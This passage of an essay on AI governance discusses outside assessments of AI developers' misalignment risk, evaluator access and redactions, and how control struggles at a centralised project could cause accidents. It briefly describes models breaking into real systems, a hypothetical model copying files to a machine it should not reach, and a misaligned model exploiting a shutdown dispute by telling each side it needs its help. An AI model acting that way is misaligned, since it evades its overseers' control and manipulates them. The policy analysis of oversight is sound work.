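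Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

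That finding is useful because the reviewers agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. A leader who saw only the word "low" would not know that the reassurance might not hold for the next, more capable model. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

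METR later had much more information for two studies that it published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the second study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

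Preparing material for outsiders can also reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

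### What assessors may publish

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what was redacted.

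Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. Those on the lowest of three levels carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Reuters notes as a further weakness that both companies choose who assesses them.

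Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

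His argument is reasonable, but a classified facility could make the same argument about nearly everything. METR's lightest review came out with no redactions, whereas its study of Anthropic's most sensitive data lost most of its evidence. It may be hard anywhere to give reviewers deep access and also publish their findings in full.

### Whether a classified site could allow this

An American precedent suggests that outsiders can report publicly on a secret site. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse took as a model for her own board, keeps inspectors at nuclear weapons sites and publishes their regular reports on faults and mistakes. But in 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting the board's access, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the following year.

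A central facility could copy much of this. Assessors with security clearances could give their full findings to a legislative committee and publish a short version with their conclusions and a statement of whether officials had removed anything important. That statement would matter most, because the public would learn from it when to distrust a reassuring summary.

At the imagined facility, the security chief could remove an assessor by withdrawing their clearance. METR can stop working with Anthropic and explain why, and customers, investors and competitors would notice. But assessors who left a classified site might be unable to give their reasons, and the facility would have no customers to lose. Its assessors would therefore need a right of appeal to someone outside the defence ministry, and a term of office that the people they inspect could not shorten.

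### How a struggle for control could cause an accident

No struggle over an AI project is known to have caused a serious accident. The following account of how one might is based on reasoning and only loose historical parallels. In 1961, for example, the French government overruled the engineers' schedule for a nuclear test during a coup attempt.

Rushed deployment is probably the most likely route. Suppose the project director expects the minister to hand half the machines to the intelligence service next month. The minister would find it harder to take the machines away if the ministries were already relying on the director's new model by then, so the director has a reason to release it before the safety tests finish. The intelligence service has a similar reason to hurry its own model, and each team can justify its haste by pointing to the other's.

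Dismissals could do slower damage. A new director who distrusts the old one's staff might replace the head of safety with an ally, and the security chief might cancel the clearances of anyone close to the losing side. These decisions, made on the basis of loyalty, would also remove people who know which faults haven't been fixed and which alarms to take seriously. Their successors could follow every written procedure and still miss a warning that the people they replaced would have recognised.

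A dispute over who can shut the system down would be the most dangerous, because it would matter when there was least time to settle it. For example, an engineer might see a model copying files to a machine it should not be able to reach, and shut it down. The site commander, who has heard rumours of a plot, might think the engineer is trying to cut off the head of government and order a restart. The director might then tell the engineers to ignore the commander. A real alarm and a political manoeuvre look the same from outside, and each side has a reason to believe the version that suits it. A misaligned model could exploit the confusion by telling each side that it needed the model's help.

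The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was also about a fault whose seriousness no independent body could judge, but it led to a shutdown, the cautious outcome. In a state facility during a crisis, the side that wanted to keep the model running might control the guards and so be able to prevent a shutdown.

Companies have power struggles too, so spreading AI among them does not remove this danger. But customers of a company in turmoil can switch to another supplier.

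A faction would gain less by ordering a false emergency stop if the stop froze everyone's access equally and only a body with no stake in the dispute could restart the system. This is only a partial remedy, because the faction could still do harm by stopping the AI when the country badly needed it.

### What would tip the balance

Tests could show, better than argument has, whether centralising would reduce theft. A government could give several companies the protection it would give a central facility, then have its best attackers try to steal dummy weights from each company and from a state laboratory. If the companies together lost no more than the laboratory did, preventing theft would no longer be a reason to centralise.

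A similar exercise could measure how quickly bad news travels. Assessors could plant harmless faults in a private project and a classified one, and record how long someone with authority takes to act on them. They would need to repeat this during a real reorganisation or budget fight, because the theory is that warnings slow down most when people fear for their jobs.

It is harder to test how China would respond to a central project, or whether one safe AI could protect everyone from an unsafe one. Researchers could examine whether China's spending and espionage rose after earlier American announcements. Audits like those in *AuditBench* give an early indication on the second question. If auditors could find nearly every planted behaviour, even in models more capable than themselves, one careful developer could do much more to protect everyone, and the case for reducing the number of projects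 would be weaker.
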